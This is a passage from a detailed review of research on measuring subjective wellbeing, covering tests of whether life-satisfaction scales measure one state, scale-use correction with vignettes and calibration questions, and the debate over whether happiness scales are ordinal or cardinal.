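| "The conditions of my life are excellent" | 0.79 | 0.66–0.95 |
| "I am satisfied with my life" | 0.72 | 0.62–0.84 |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" | 0.85 | 0.73–0.99 |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |

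Four of the statements predict survival, but the one about changing almost nothing does not. A low loading would explain part of the gap. Roughly, an item with three quarters of the loading of the first three should have a risk ratio of about 0.81, just outside the interval for that statement.

The formal test combines all five items into a single statistic that measures how far the differences depart from proportionality. Five items allow four independent comparisons (four degrees of freedom), so the statistic should be about 4 if the structural interpretation is true. Among the 12,135 people with complete records, it was 57.25. A value that high would arise by chance about once in 90 billion samples.

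This version of the test relies on estimates of the loadings, which assume that the error terms are unrelated to one another. That assumption could be false here because two of the statements look back over the respondent's life, and answers to them may share something that answers to the other three lack. This would distort the loadings and could lead to a false rejection. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt devised a second version that doesn't use the loadings but needs at least three groups. If the gap between two groups is twice as large on one item as on another, then the gap between any other two groups must also be twice as large on that item. The researchers formed four groups by whether people had died and whether, in an earlier wave of the survey, they had exercised at least once a week. With 10,362 people and eight degrees of freedom, the statistic was 141.73, when it should have been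 about 8.

### What the rejection leaves standing

The result is strong evidence against the claim that the SWLS measures a single state through which all the causes and effects of the five answers run. It is weaker evidence about how wrong the claim is, because the test statistic grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and in a large enough survey even a trivial departure will lead to rejection. With 1,000 people, the same discrepancies would give a statistic of about 8.4 on average in the first test, below the conventional threshold of 9.5. The risk ratios are a better guide to size, and the difference between 0.72 and 0.98 is not trivial, but much of it comes from one statement. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt suggest that the other four might give more similar results without it, though they warn that the four could still differ for other outcomes or treatments.

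The test also doesn't show why proportionality fails. The risk ratios adjust for age, but the two formal tests don't. They don't need to, because under the structural interpretation age too should affect the answers only through η. So the rejection may have little to do with how regret affects survival. The tests could reject proportionality just because 85-year-olds are more likely than 60-year-olds to die within four years and may also think differently about living their lives over, for reasons unrelated to how satisfied they are.

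If the one-state model fails, there may still be real states behind the answers. An answer on a form doesn't itself prolong anyone's life, so if the items have separate effects, those effects presumably come from whatever lies behind each answer, such as comfortable living conditions or an absence of regret. Satisfaction with the present may be one real state and contentment with the past another. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt list several such possibilities and don't choose between them. They still consider the SWLS a useful scale that captures important aspects of how people see their lives.

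A companion paper, *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020), explains how to use such a scale without assuming a common cause. Using the score as an outcome is simple. A government that cares equally about all five items can average them and try to raise the average. Using the score as a cause takes more care. Suppose a study finds that people who score 25 live longer than similar people who score 24. There are many ways to score 25, and they may have different effects. VanderWeele proposes imagining a trial that gives each participant in one group the full set of answers of a randomly chosen person who scores 25, and each participant in the other group those of a randomly chosen person who scores 24. If the researchers have dealt with confounding, their estimate is the average difference between those groups. It applies to the mixtures of answers that people have now,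 so a programme that raised scores through an unusual mixture could have quite different results.

His main example is an index of social integration in a study by Chang and others of 76,362 American nurses. The index adds up religious attendance, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. The most integrated quarter had 0.79 times the rate of new coronary heart disease of the least integrated quarter. When the components were taken separately, attending religious services more than once a week was associated with a similar reduction (0.82), and the estimates for the other components were all close to 1. A doctor who saw only the figure for the whole index might advise patients to make more friends, though this study provides no support for that advice.

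If a model is not structural, an intervention can change the factor structure. Suppose five items each have a loading of 0.7, so every pair correlates at 0.49 and one factor fits perfectly. A new therapy then helps people make peace with their past, which raises the two items about the past by one standard deviation and leaves the other three unchanged. Once a random half of the population has had the therapy, those two items correlate at about 0.59 with each other and only 0.44 with the rest, and an analyst would find two factors instead of one. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that this can't happen under the structural interpretation, because every effect would have to pass through η. So even if a study validated a scale before a policy began, the scale may not work the same way afterwards.

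### A common factor or a causal system?

The mortality test concerns five statements about satisfaction. Busseri looked more broadly at life satisfaction, positive affect and negative affect, to find out whether the three behave like signs of one underlying state or like a causal system in which feelings influence satisfaction. He used three long-running surveys, which questioned 6,203 Americans three times at intervals of about nine years, 19,723 Germans in up to 13 annual waves, and 12,937 Australians in up to 20.

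His model splits each score into a person's long-run level and their deviation from it at a given wave. This separates differences between people from changes within a person, which a one-time survey cannot do. The model allows for a common factor at both levels and estimates whether an unusually good or bad score on one component predicts scores on the others at the next wave. The loadings on the common factor were as follows.

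| Survey and level | Life satisfaction | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, between people | 0.74 | 0.97 | −0.84 |
| Germany, between people | 0.99 | 0.69 | −0.60 |
| Australia, between people | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.85 |
| United States, within a person | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.61 |
| Germany, within a person | 0.56 | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Australia, within a person | 0.34 | 0.71 | −0.65 |

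If feelings influence satisfaction but not the reverse, a change in mood should predict a later change in satisfaction, and a change in satisfaction should not predict a later change in mood. Busseri found effects of similar size in both directions in Germany and Australia. In Germany, positive affect predicted satisfaction a year later with a standardized effect of 0.06, and satisfaction predicted later positive affect with an effect of 0.07. In Australia the two figures were 0.07 and 0.06. Some of the American effects had the wrong sign, with more positive affect at one wave predicting slightly more negative affect nine years later. Busseri concludes that the evidence favours a common factor, along with some spill-over among all three components.

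The case against a one-way system is fairly good, at least over a year or more, but it is less clear that these data support a common state. One factor can nearly always fit three components, so the high loadings show that the components move together but not why. People who consult their mood while deciding how satisfied they are do so within seconds, and an annual survey would show only that the two answers rise and fall in the same year. Busseri's model would then attribute to the common factor an effect that feelings had directly on satisfaction.

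The factor also differs between countries. In the United States and Australia it consists mostly of positive affect, while in Germany the long-run factor is almost identical to life satisfaction. Busseri suggests this is partly because the German survey measured positive affect with a single question about happiness, and the German word for "happy" has more to do with luck than the English one. But if the factor's content depends this much on the questions, it is hard to treat it as an established quantity that all three surveys measured. The within-person results still show that the correlation is not just a difference between cheerful and gloomy people, because when people's satisfaction is above their own average, their feelings also tend to be better than usual.

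### Numbers that predict what people do

Feelings have no units and nobody can check the number a person picks, so the answers might not track anything. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tried to find out whether they do by looking at what people did next. They used annual surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health. They then checked whether the same people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year. They reasoned that people who leave a situation reveal that they were unhappy with it.

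In all three countries, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave, and the relationship was roughly linear. This held when Kaiser and Oswald compared people with themselves in other years, so it doesn't just reflect some people being prone both to give low ratings and to leave. They also compared the single rating with a group of economic and social variables, including income, employment, education, marital status, household size and region. The rating explained more of the variation in nine of the twelve comparisons, though most of the margins were small. For German house moves, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other variables 8.9%. British job changes had one of the larger gaps, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The other variables did better for Australian house moves and for hospital stays in Britain and Australia, even though the researchers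 had no comparable measures of people's actual health to include.

So the numbers aren't arbitrary. When people rate their job a 3, we learn something about them that we couldn't learn from their income and education. But these ratings cover particular parts of life, and the result could hold for each part even if there were no overall state of wellbeing. The ratings may also reflect more than feelings. Someone who has already decided to leave a partner will probably give the relationship a low score, and someone who rates their health poorly may simply know that they are ill.

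Genetic evidence has similar limits. Identical twins resemble each other in reported wellbeing more than fraternal twins do, which suggests that genes influence the answers, and random ticking could not produce that pattern. The genes might affect a state of wellbeing, but they might also affect temperament or a lasting tendency to choose high numbers. The proportionality test also applies to genetic variants. If one state lies behind the SWLS, each variant's effects on the five items should be proportional to the items' loadings. Evidence that genes influence the total score doesn't show whether they do so through one state or several.

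### The dispute over validation

Psychologists call a questionnaire valid if it measures what they intend it to. Since they can't compare the answers with the state itself, they use construct validation, which means checking whether the scores fit what else is known. For example, they would expect scores on a wellbeing scale to correlate with health and friendship but not with sharp eyesight.

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) think that construct validation is sound in principle. Physicists also had to improve their thermometers and their ideas about temperature together, with neither fixed in advance. But Alexandrova and Haybron argue that in practice the checks are too easy to pass. One piece of evidence for the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) was a correlation of 0.43, among 53 elderly people in Illinois, between their scores and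 interview ratings of how active and self-directed they were. Nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, and common sense can explain almost any result, since people already believe both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't.

Two rival measures can therefore both pass. In one large international survey, people's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their feelings were more closely related to things like being treated with respect, having friends to count on and learning something new. Some researchers prefer life evaluation because it responds more to income and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why that should make it the better measure. If hedonists are right, wellbeing may not depend very much on income or good government. Statistics can describe how the two measures differ, but choosing between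 them requires a view about what wellbeing is.

Alexandrova and Haybron find the same avoidance of theory in PANAS, the widely used list of high-energy emotions. Its designers began with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to shorten it. "Attentive" and "alert" survived, but joy and sadness did not, though most people would think these matter more to how someone's life is going. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also require normative validity, meaning that a measure must reflect whatever makes the thing it measures important for wellbeing.

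Alexandrova defends the possibility of measuring wellbeing in *Is Well-being a Number?*, which summarizes part of her 2017 book, but she starts from an objection that she thinks is basically sound. The objection is that a person's wellbeing involves many goods, such as health, love and achievement, and how much of each is best depends on that person's history and identity. More of one good can spoil the whole, as more of one ingredient can spoil a stew. A scale that adds up the same items by the same rule for everyone can't account for this.

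Alexandrova answers that the objection applies only to a person's overall wellbeing, and that researchers can measure the wellbeing of a kind of person in a particular situation. For example, unaccompanied refugee children in Europe differ from one another, but they generally all need safety, food and care, and a child without these has very low wellbeing. One reader replied that this makes wellbeing measurable only in the way that a box is. We can measure a box's length, width and height, but we can't use those measurements alone to say which of two boxes is "more". Alexandrova answered that within a specific context, researchers can find non-arbitrary rules for combining the dimensions. That is plausible when a group lacks something as basic as food. It is harder to see what the rule would be for a country's adult population, which is what national life satisfaction figures describe.

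Lange and Grünbaum argue that construct validation can reassure a sceptic only if researchers are willing to revise their theory of wellbeing as well as their questionnaire. Suppose a university measures its students' wellbeing by their self-discovery, on the theory that wellbeing consists in developing one's abilities. It then finds that high scorers are no less depressed than other students, and that a scale of pleasant and unpleasant feelings fits the other evidence much better. Empirically minded researchers could take this as a reason to revise their theory. Many moral philosophers could not, because they think argument and thought experiments settle what makes a life go well. Since they would accept no survey result as evidence against their theory, a favourable result doesn't support it either.

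Restricting the claim to particular groups, as Alexandrova does, doesn't help either. A hedonist would say that the wellbeing of refugee children is also a matter of how they feel, whatever the correlations turn out to be. Lange and Grünbaum say that defenders of measurement need a separate argument against this approach to philosophy, though they don't claim that the approach is correct. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, adds that even a fully validated measure might not matter in the way its users suppose.

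These objections apply less to subjective wellbeing than to wellbeing as a whole. Whether people judge their lives to be good and how often they feel sad are psychological questions. A philosopher who thinks that neither is what makes a life go well can still accept a scale that measures them. But researchers still make value judgements when they decide what to include. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt treat the question of whether an absence of regret belongs in a measure of life satisfaction as conceptual. The regret statement differs from the other four in how it relates to mortality, but someone who thinks that a good life is one you would choose to live again has no reason to drop it because it doesn't predict survival.

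## Does a seven mean the same from one person to the next?

Even if researchers agreed on what belongs in a measure of life satisfaction, they could compare two people's scores only if both people turned their state into a number in the same way. The rulers that people lay along their lives can differ in where they start and in how far apart the marks are. Economists put both differences into one equation:

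report = shifter + stretcher × state + error

The shifter raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount. The stretcher is how many points their answer changes when their state changes by one point. The error is the random part of a single answer.

Suppose Maria and Tom both report 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, with no error. Maria's shifter is 0 and her stretcher is 1, so her state is 70. Tom's shifter is 40 and his stretcher is 0.5, so his state is (70 − 40) / 0.5 = 60. Maria is better off, although they gave the same answer. In other states they would report the following.

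| State | Maria's report | Tom's report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 |

Tom's numbers are too high when his state is below 80 and too low when it is above 80, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. If both lives improve by 10 points, Maria reports 10 more and Tom only 5 more, so someone trying to raise the total of reported scores would gain twice as much by helping Maria. Economists with several years of data often compare people only with their own earlier answers. This removes the shifter, provided it stays the same, but it leaves the stretcher, so Tom's improvements still count half as much as Maria's.

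An analyst who sees only two 70s can't tell that Maria and Tom use the scale differently. To find out, researchers need them to rate something that is the same for both.

### Vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person's life, which respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Suppose one vignette describes a life at 20 and another a life at 80. Maria rates them 20 and 80, while Tom rates them 50 and 80. The lives differ by 60 points and Tom's ratings by 30, so his stretcher is 0.5 and his shifter is 80 − 0.5 × 80 = 40. Researchers can use these to convert his rating of 70 to (70 − 40) / 0.5 = 60.

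Nobody knows the true state of an imaginary person, so researchers have to choose someone's scale as the standard, such as the average respondent's. With that standard, a corrected score estimates the number the average respondent would give if they were in Tom's state, not a true amount of wellbeing.

Gary King and others developed the vignette method in 2004, and Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest later proposed it for wellbeing surveys (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, 2023). The economist Angus Deaton and others doubted that respondents all rate the same thing. Some people may feel more empathy for the person in the vignette. A vignette also leaves out most of that person's life, and respondents may fill the gaps with details from their own. A wealthy respondent might picture a man with back pain in a comfortable house, while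 a poor respondent pictures him struggling with the rent. If the wealthy respondent rates the vignette higher as a result, the analyst will conclude that she is a generous rater and lower her rating of her own life, which removes a real difference between the two respondents.

Deaton also argued that people may be unable to imagine a situation very different from their own. He pointed out that one way to check the method is to see whether people whose own situation matches a vignette give it the same rating as they give themselves.

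### Rating the darkness of a circle

Benjamin and colleagues get around some of these objections by asking people to rate things that have nothing to do with their lives. They use "calibration questions", whose true answers should be the same for everyone even though the scale has no physical units. In one, respondents see a grey circle and rate how dark it is from 0 (the lowest level possible) to 100 (the highest level possible). If someone rates every circle as very dark, the ratings probably reflect how that person uses the scale.

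The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 5,970 who completed the survey in 2022, 3,358 passed the quality checks and answered the main demographic questions. Participants rated 33 aspects of their own lives over the past year and answered 18 calibration questions. Nine of these were visual, about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on a made-up continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and local crime. Each topic had three questions, at a low, a middle and a high level.

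People who gave higher ratings to the visual questions also tended to give higher ratings to their own lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but it is hard to explain unless some people favour higher numbers. The correlation between vignette ratings and people's ratings of their own lives was 0.39. Vignettes may capture more of the habits that matter when people rate their lives, or respondents may be projecting their own circumstances, as Deaton feared. The survey's instructions even told them to imagine their own life with only the stated details changed. When the researchers later asked about other people's lives instead, the correlations were nearly identical, and they concluded that respondents fill in unstated details to about the same extent either way.

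To get from these answers to corrected results, Benjamin and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. A straight line converts any person's scale into any other person's. If Tom says 50 where Maria says 20, and both say 80 at the top, he will say 65 where she says 50.
2. Everyone perceives the thing in a calibration question in the same way.
3. People use the scale for their own wellbeing as they do, on average, for the calibration questions.
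4. The random errors are unrelated to one another and to people's wellbeing, stretchers and background.

The evidence for the straight line is fairly good. When the researchers took two groups, such as people with and without full-time jobs, and plotted their average ratings against each other, the points fell close to a straight line. Individual answers were much messier, and respondents put the three items in a set in the intended order only 68% of the time.

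The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy together. People probably perceive a grey circle in much the same way, apart from differences in eyesight and screen brightness, but they may not rate circles as they rate their lives. They are more likely to rate a vignette about life satisfaction as they rate their lives, but they may fill in its gaps differently. Caspar Kaiser, the Warwick economist who studied ratings and later behaviour with Oswald, called this trade-off the crux, according to the *Workshop Summary* (2026) from The Unjournal, an organization that publishes expert evaluations of research. Daniel Benjamin replied that filling in the gaps does not invalidate the method unless people ignore the vignette altogether.

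### How much people differ

Benjamin and colleagues measure the shifter at about 60 on the scale, the point where it is unrelated to the stretcher. Tom, who reports 70 for a state of 60, has a shifter of 10. The standard deviation of the shifter across the sample was 7.9 points, so Tom would be only somewhat unusual. The stretcher also varied, with 95% of values between 0.4 and 1.6. Two people in the same state can easily report numbers 10 points apart without either making a mistake.

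The main random error term is larger still, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, twice that of the shifter. This is why the researchers don't try to correct individual scores. To correct Tom's score, they would have to divide by his stretcher, which they can't estimate well even with 18 calibration questions. If they estimated it at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and got his other numbers right, his corrected score would be (70 − 40) / 0.25 = 120, which is off the scale. They instead estimate averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample.

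Some people rate everything generously, and others only particular subjects. To separate these habits, the researchers gave 701 respondents a much longer survey, with 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects. On average, habits common to all subjects accounted for about three fifths of the differences in scale use. A correction based on circles, lines and assorted vignettes can therefore remove much of the problem for life satisfaction, but probably not all. When the researchers left out the visual questions and the vignettes on public matters such as government corruption, the share due to common habits rose to about three quarters, although shared projection could explain part of the rise.

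These habits are partly stable. When 2,472 respondents answered the 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variance in shifters and 89% of the variance in stretchers persisted, so people change how high they rate things more than how widely they spread their ratings. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones therefore removes only part of the shifter, which also complicates the evidence on adaptation.

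### What the correction changes

The 2023 paper uses regressions to estimate how wellbeing varies with people's circumstances, before and after correction. The table shows some of the results in points on the 0 to 100 scale. "No anxiety" is a rating of how free people feel from anxiety, so higher is better.

| Circumstance | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | No anxiety, raw | No anxiety, corrected |
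|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log household income | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Religious attendance, per step from 0 to 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The correction barely changes the results for life satisfaction, but for anxiety it removes half of the apparent advantage of religious attendance and a third of that of marriage. The reason is the same as in the table for Maria and Tom, whose answers agree at 80 and diverge lower down. In this sample, different groups gave similar average answers to calibration questions with an average rating near 70, but their answers differed more on those near 55. Average life satisfaction is about 67 and average "no anxiety" is 54, so scale use distorts comparisons between groups much more for anxiety.

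The correction has its largest effect on inequality. The variance of life satisfaction falls from 662 to 274, and the variance of each of the other three main wellbeing questions falls by more than half. But about four fifths of the reduction comes from removing random error and only a fifth from correcting for differences in scale use, so these differences account for roughly 12% of the raw variance in life satisfaction. The researchers assumed that errors are as large on wellbeing questions as on calibration questions. When they used repeated answers to remove only the error that varies from one occasion to the next, the variance fell by about half as much.

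Scale use also affects factor analyses of wellbeing. A habit of choosing high numbers raises the correlations between answers and random error lowers them, and in these data random error had the stronger effect. After correction, the first factor accounted for 67% of the variance in the 33 ratings, up from 47%. The raw data also had a weak second factor, which loaded most heavily on the questions with the highest average ratings. The researchers think it came from differences in how widely people spread their answers rather than from a second kind of wellbeing. Someone who spreads their answers widely will be further above average on questions with high averages and further below on those with low ones, which is enough to create a pattern across questions.

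Benjamin and colleagues tested whether the correction improves measurement by applying it to height and weight, which can also be reported in physical units. People rated their height from 0 to 100 and, elsewhere in the survey, gave it in feet and inches. With both measures standardized, the correction raised the slope between them from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For weight, the slope rose from 0.40 to 0.91. This is encouraging, but removing random error would have raised both slopes even if everyone had used the scale identically, so the improvement isn't all due to correcting for scale use.

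### The new sample

The finding that life satisfaction regressions hardly change has not held up well. At the March 2026 workshop, Benjamin presented a revised version of the paper with about 10,000 respondents from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. They rated three vignettes about life satisfaction and answered three visual questions. The correction below uses the calibration questions on life satisfaction itself.

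| Circumstance | Raw | Corrected | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log income | 3.65 | 5.93 | 62% |
| Age | 2.49 | 3.46 | 39% |
| Unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 | 24% |
| Married | 5.21 | 5.47 | 5% |

The correction changes the estimated effect of income the most, which implies that people with higher incomes rated the same vignettes lower than others did. They may have stricter standards for a high number, in which case the raw data understate how much better off they are. It may also be harder for them to imagine living a modest life than it is for people who already live one, in which case the correction exaggerates the effect of income. The new sample and the different calibration questions could both explain why the results changed more than in 2023.

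The correction also affects the price that economists put on unemployment, which they calculate by dividing the coefficient on unemployment by the coefficient on income. Ori Heffetz, one of the paper's authors, said at the workshop that the correction could change this price by a factor of five, but the coefficients in the table imply a much smaller change. The new data also include the height and weight test. After correction, the correlation between subjective and actual height rose from 0.49 to 0.60, and the correlation for weight rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

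Two economists had already evaluated the 2023 version for The Unjournal. In *Evaluation 1*, Kaiser (2025) called it a major methodological innovation but asked for more diverse and reliable samples. The new panel partly meets that request, though it is still American. In slides for the workshop, Kaiser (2026) asked whether the results would hold in other cultures and in the established surveys that most researchers use. He also suggested repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the estimates hardly changed, it would be more plausible that people perceive the questions in the same way.

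Kaiser's main concern at the workshop was that nobody knows how interventions affect scale use. Suppose a charity randomly assigns people to therapy. Randomization should give the two groups a similar mix of shifters and stretchers, which takes care of existing differences in generosity. But therapy might also teach people to judge everything less harshly, and their scores would then go up even if their state did not. Kaiser thinks researchers should include vignettes in the trials, and that two would be enough to apply the method. His coauthor Miles Kimball proposed also asking participants about something measurable, such as height, both in physical units and on the subjective scale. Together with calibration questions, this could separate a change in scale use from a wish to please the researchers.

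In *Evaluation 2*, Prati (2025) called the paper extraordinary. In his fuller comments, published by The Unjournal, he points out that even two extra questions take up valuable space in a large survey and demand effort from respondents. He suspects this is one reason vignettes have not caught on in 20 years. It is also unclear how well the correction works with only two or three calibration questions, since most of the evidence comes from 18 or more.

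### Why people might agree without being told

The philosopher Michael Plant is more optimistic that raw scores can be compared between people. He works at the Happier Lives Institute, a charity that evaluates other charities by their effect on wellbeing. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024), he asks how a sensible person would use a vague scale if they wanted to be understood.

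Plant begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative, and that speakers choose their words so that listeners will understand them. Someone rating their happiness will therefore try to use the numbers as they expect other people to. Respondents can't confer, but people can often coordinate without talking. Two friends who lose each other in a station may both go to the information desk because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. Plant thinks a happiness scale has two of them. One is to treat all the steps as equal, and the other is to let the ends stand for the happiest and unhappiest that anyone can realistically be. If everyone chooses these, a 7 means the same level of happiness from one person to the next.

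Plant says that this account describes what would be rational and does not prove that people do it. It also fits Gallup's ladder less well than some other questions, because the ladder's wording encourages each respondent to set a personal maximum.

The calibration data show that individuals do not converge very closely on one rule for using the scale. If nearly everyone used the same rule, the stretchers would cluster near 1 instead of ranging from 0.4 to 1.6. But Plant's conclusion doesn't require every individual to agree. He distinguishes random noise from systematic bias, and over many people only bias distorts the average. If some people say 7 where the rest say 6, and just as many say 5, the average is still 6.

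For averages, the results of Benjamin and colleagues mostly support him. The correction raised average life satisfaction by only about one point out of 100, and demographic characteristics explained just 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% of that in stretchers. Most differences in scale use are therefore between people within the same group, and they tend to cancel out in the group's average. They still affect measures of inequality, because random differences in scale use add to the variance. Small systematic differences can also matter when the effect under study is small, as with religious attendance and anxiety.

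Plant also reviews the evidence and concludes that any systematic differences are small enough to leave most findings intact. In the worst case he considers plausible, women would turn out happier than men rather than less happy, and the rankings of countries would change slightly. The conclusion about countries is the least secure, since an American sample can't show whether Finns and Americans use the scale alike. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study by Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez, who found that countries' average wellbeing scores are related to the pass marks in their schools. One explanation is that people learn from school grades what counts as a good number.

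Plant's Happier Lives Institute has tried to test comparability directly. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* describes its pilot survey of 128 people, which was too small to give clear estimates of comparability but found tentative evidence that the steps of the scale are roughly equal. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents placed the point of being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3 on average. An average near the middle fits Plant's account, but it could also come from people who disagreed widely about where that point lies.

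A substantial share of respondents use only 0, 5 and 10 on the 0-to-10 scale, according to a draft paper by Barrington-Leigh (2026), *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?* This can't be described as shifting or stretching the scale. A person who does this will keep answering 5 through a moderate improvement in their life and then jump to 10. The draft describes the share of such people as predictable. If they are more common in some groups than in others, their errors may not cancel out when researchers compare groups.

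### When people answer different questions

Plant, following Fleurbaey and Blanchet, notes that before respondents choose a number, they must decide which information is relevant and then how good their life is in light of it. Two sisters with identical lives who use the scale correctly and in the same way could still report 50 and 80, because one is rating her own past month and the other is rating how her whole family has fared over many years.

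Wellbeing questions leave a lot of room for interpretation. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021), economists asked respondents which areas of life and what period they had considered when answering common questions on happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder, and whether they had thought about other people's wellbeing as well as their own. Previous studies had made conflicting assumptions about all of these.

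At the workshop, Heffetz said that people's interpretations vary more when a question is broader. Nearly everyone understands a question about leg pain in the same way, but people asked to place their whole life on a ladder have very different things in mind. He added that these interpretations vary systematically with demographics, and that an intervention could change them too. Even the period people think about can change a programme's apparent benefit by a factor of ten, because a few good weeks will noticeably raise an answer about this month but hardly move an answer about a lifetime.

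Vignettes can't fully solve this problem. Suppose one vignette describes a rich man with no friends and another a poor man with many. Maria thinks the rich man has the better life, but Tom disagrees. No shifter and positive stretcher can turn her ratings into his, because they rank the two lives in opposite order. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their first assumption may fail in this way for a question as broad as life satisfaction. This is one reason they favour asking about narrower aspects of life, such as memory or safety, and then combining the answers. Respondents are more likely to agree on what those questions mean, but someone still has to decide how much each aspect counts.

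## Are the steps of the scale equal?

Even if Maria and Tom used the scale the same way, averaging their answers might be a mistake. If Maria goes from 3 to 4 while Tom drops from 8 to 7, the average stays the same, which is right only if the two steps are equally large. The survey question doesn't ask people to make them equal. A 7 is better than a 6 and worse than an 8, but we don't know by how much. Economists call a scale ordinal if its numbers only give an order, and cardinal if the distances between them are also meaningful.

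Unequal steps can change which of two groups is better off on average. Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answer 3 and the other half 10. B has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. Taking the natural logarithm of each answer keeps the answers in the same order but makes the step from 3 to 4 nearly three times as large as the step from 9 to 10. A then has the higher average, 1.79 to 1.70.

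A much milder change would also put A ahead. Half of B are at 3, three steps below A, and the other half are at 10, four steps above, so the steps between 3 and 6 only need to be more than a third larger than those between 6 and 10.

### Bond and Lang's argument

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Bond and Lang argue that nearly any comparison of average happiness can be reversed like this. An answer such as "pretty happy" covers a range of states. To estimate a group's average state, researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) and look for the curve that puts the observed share of people in each range. Bond and Lang give this made-up example.

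| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

B looks happier at both ends of the scale. If "pretty happy" covers the range from 0 to 1, the fitted curve for A has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.60 and 0.68 for B. But B's curve is wider, so it has more people at the very bottom, below about −0.16. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives these people more weight, and enough stretching puts A's average ahead. If each unit of happiness is larger than the unit above it by a constant factor, that factor must be nearly six for this to happen.

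If happiness in two groups follows bell curves, some relabelling of the scale will reverse their ranking unless the standard deviations are exactly equal, which almost never happens in large samples. Bond and Lang applied this to nine prominent findings and reversed them. In a ranking of 59 countries in their 2018 appendix, Nigeria came first on a scale that stretched the top and last on one that stretched the bottom.

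The argument holds even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang assume that both groups' happiness follows the same kind of curve, with tails that go on forever, as do researchers who use the standard methods. More controversially, they assume that every relabelling that keeps the order is as good as any other, on the grounds that the data fit all of them equally well. That is true of the survey answers alone, but other evidence could show that people space the numbers fairly evenly.

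### When no relabelling can reverse a result

Some comparisons survive even if we know nothing about the spacing. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, derived a condition that identifies them. It follows from a way of rewriting the difference between two averages:

average of B − average of A = sum over all steps of (size of step × difference in share above it)

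The "difference in share above it" is the share of B whose answers are above that step minus the share of A whose answers are. In the opening example, this difference is −50 percentage points for each of the three steps between 3 and 6, because half of B and all of A are above them. It is +50 points for each of the four steps between 6 and 10. If the steps are equal, the total is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, which is B's lead. Making the lower steps larger gives the negative terms more weight.

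A step can't have a negative size, so some relabelling can reverse the result if and only if the differences have different signs. The same condition applies to regressions that control for other characteristics.

Kaiser and Vendrik applied it to 557,999 observations from a German survey with a 0-to-10 scale. When they added controls and compared people with themselves in other years, no relabelling could reverse the finding that satisfaction is higher with income and marriage and lower with unemployment. In a simpler analysis without controls, relabelling could reverse the income result, but only if it made each step about 24 times as large as the one below. Even a ratio of 2.7 would make the top step about 8,000 times as large as the bottom one.

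Results from three-option scales are easier to reverse by relabelling. As American incomes grew between 1973 and 2006, the shares of people calling themselves "not too happy" and "very happy" both fell. Average happiness fell slightly if the steps are equal, but rose if the lower step is more than 2.11 times as large as the upper one. Kaiser and Vendrik matched the three answers to those on a ten-point scale and estimated that the lower step is about 1.6 times as large, so a reversal isn't far-fetched. But no relabelling would have made the rise statistically significant.

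Bond and Lang could still object that the condition assumes people who give the same answer are, on average, in the same state in both groups. If the "very happy" people in one group are much happier than those in the other, the shares won't show it. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such hidden differences speculative. This reply is more convincing for long scales than for short ones. In 2006, 32% of Americans said they were "very happy", and the happiness of people in such a large group could differ widely. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) checked longer scales directly in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They measured life satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale, and the regression results were nearly identical.

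### Response times and medians

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses response times to detect differences in happiness between people who give the same answer. People near the borderline between "happy" and "unhappy" have to think about which to choose, so quicker answers should come from people further from it. If one group's "happy" answers are faster than another's, its members may be happier than the answers alone show.

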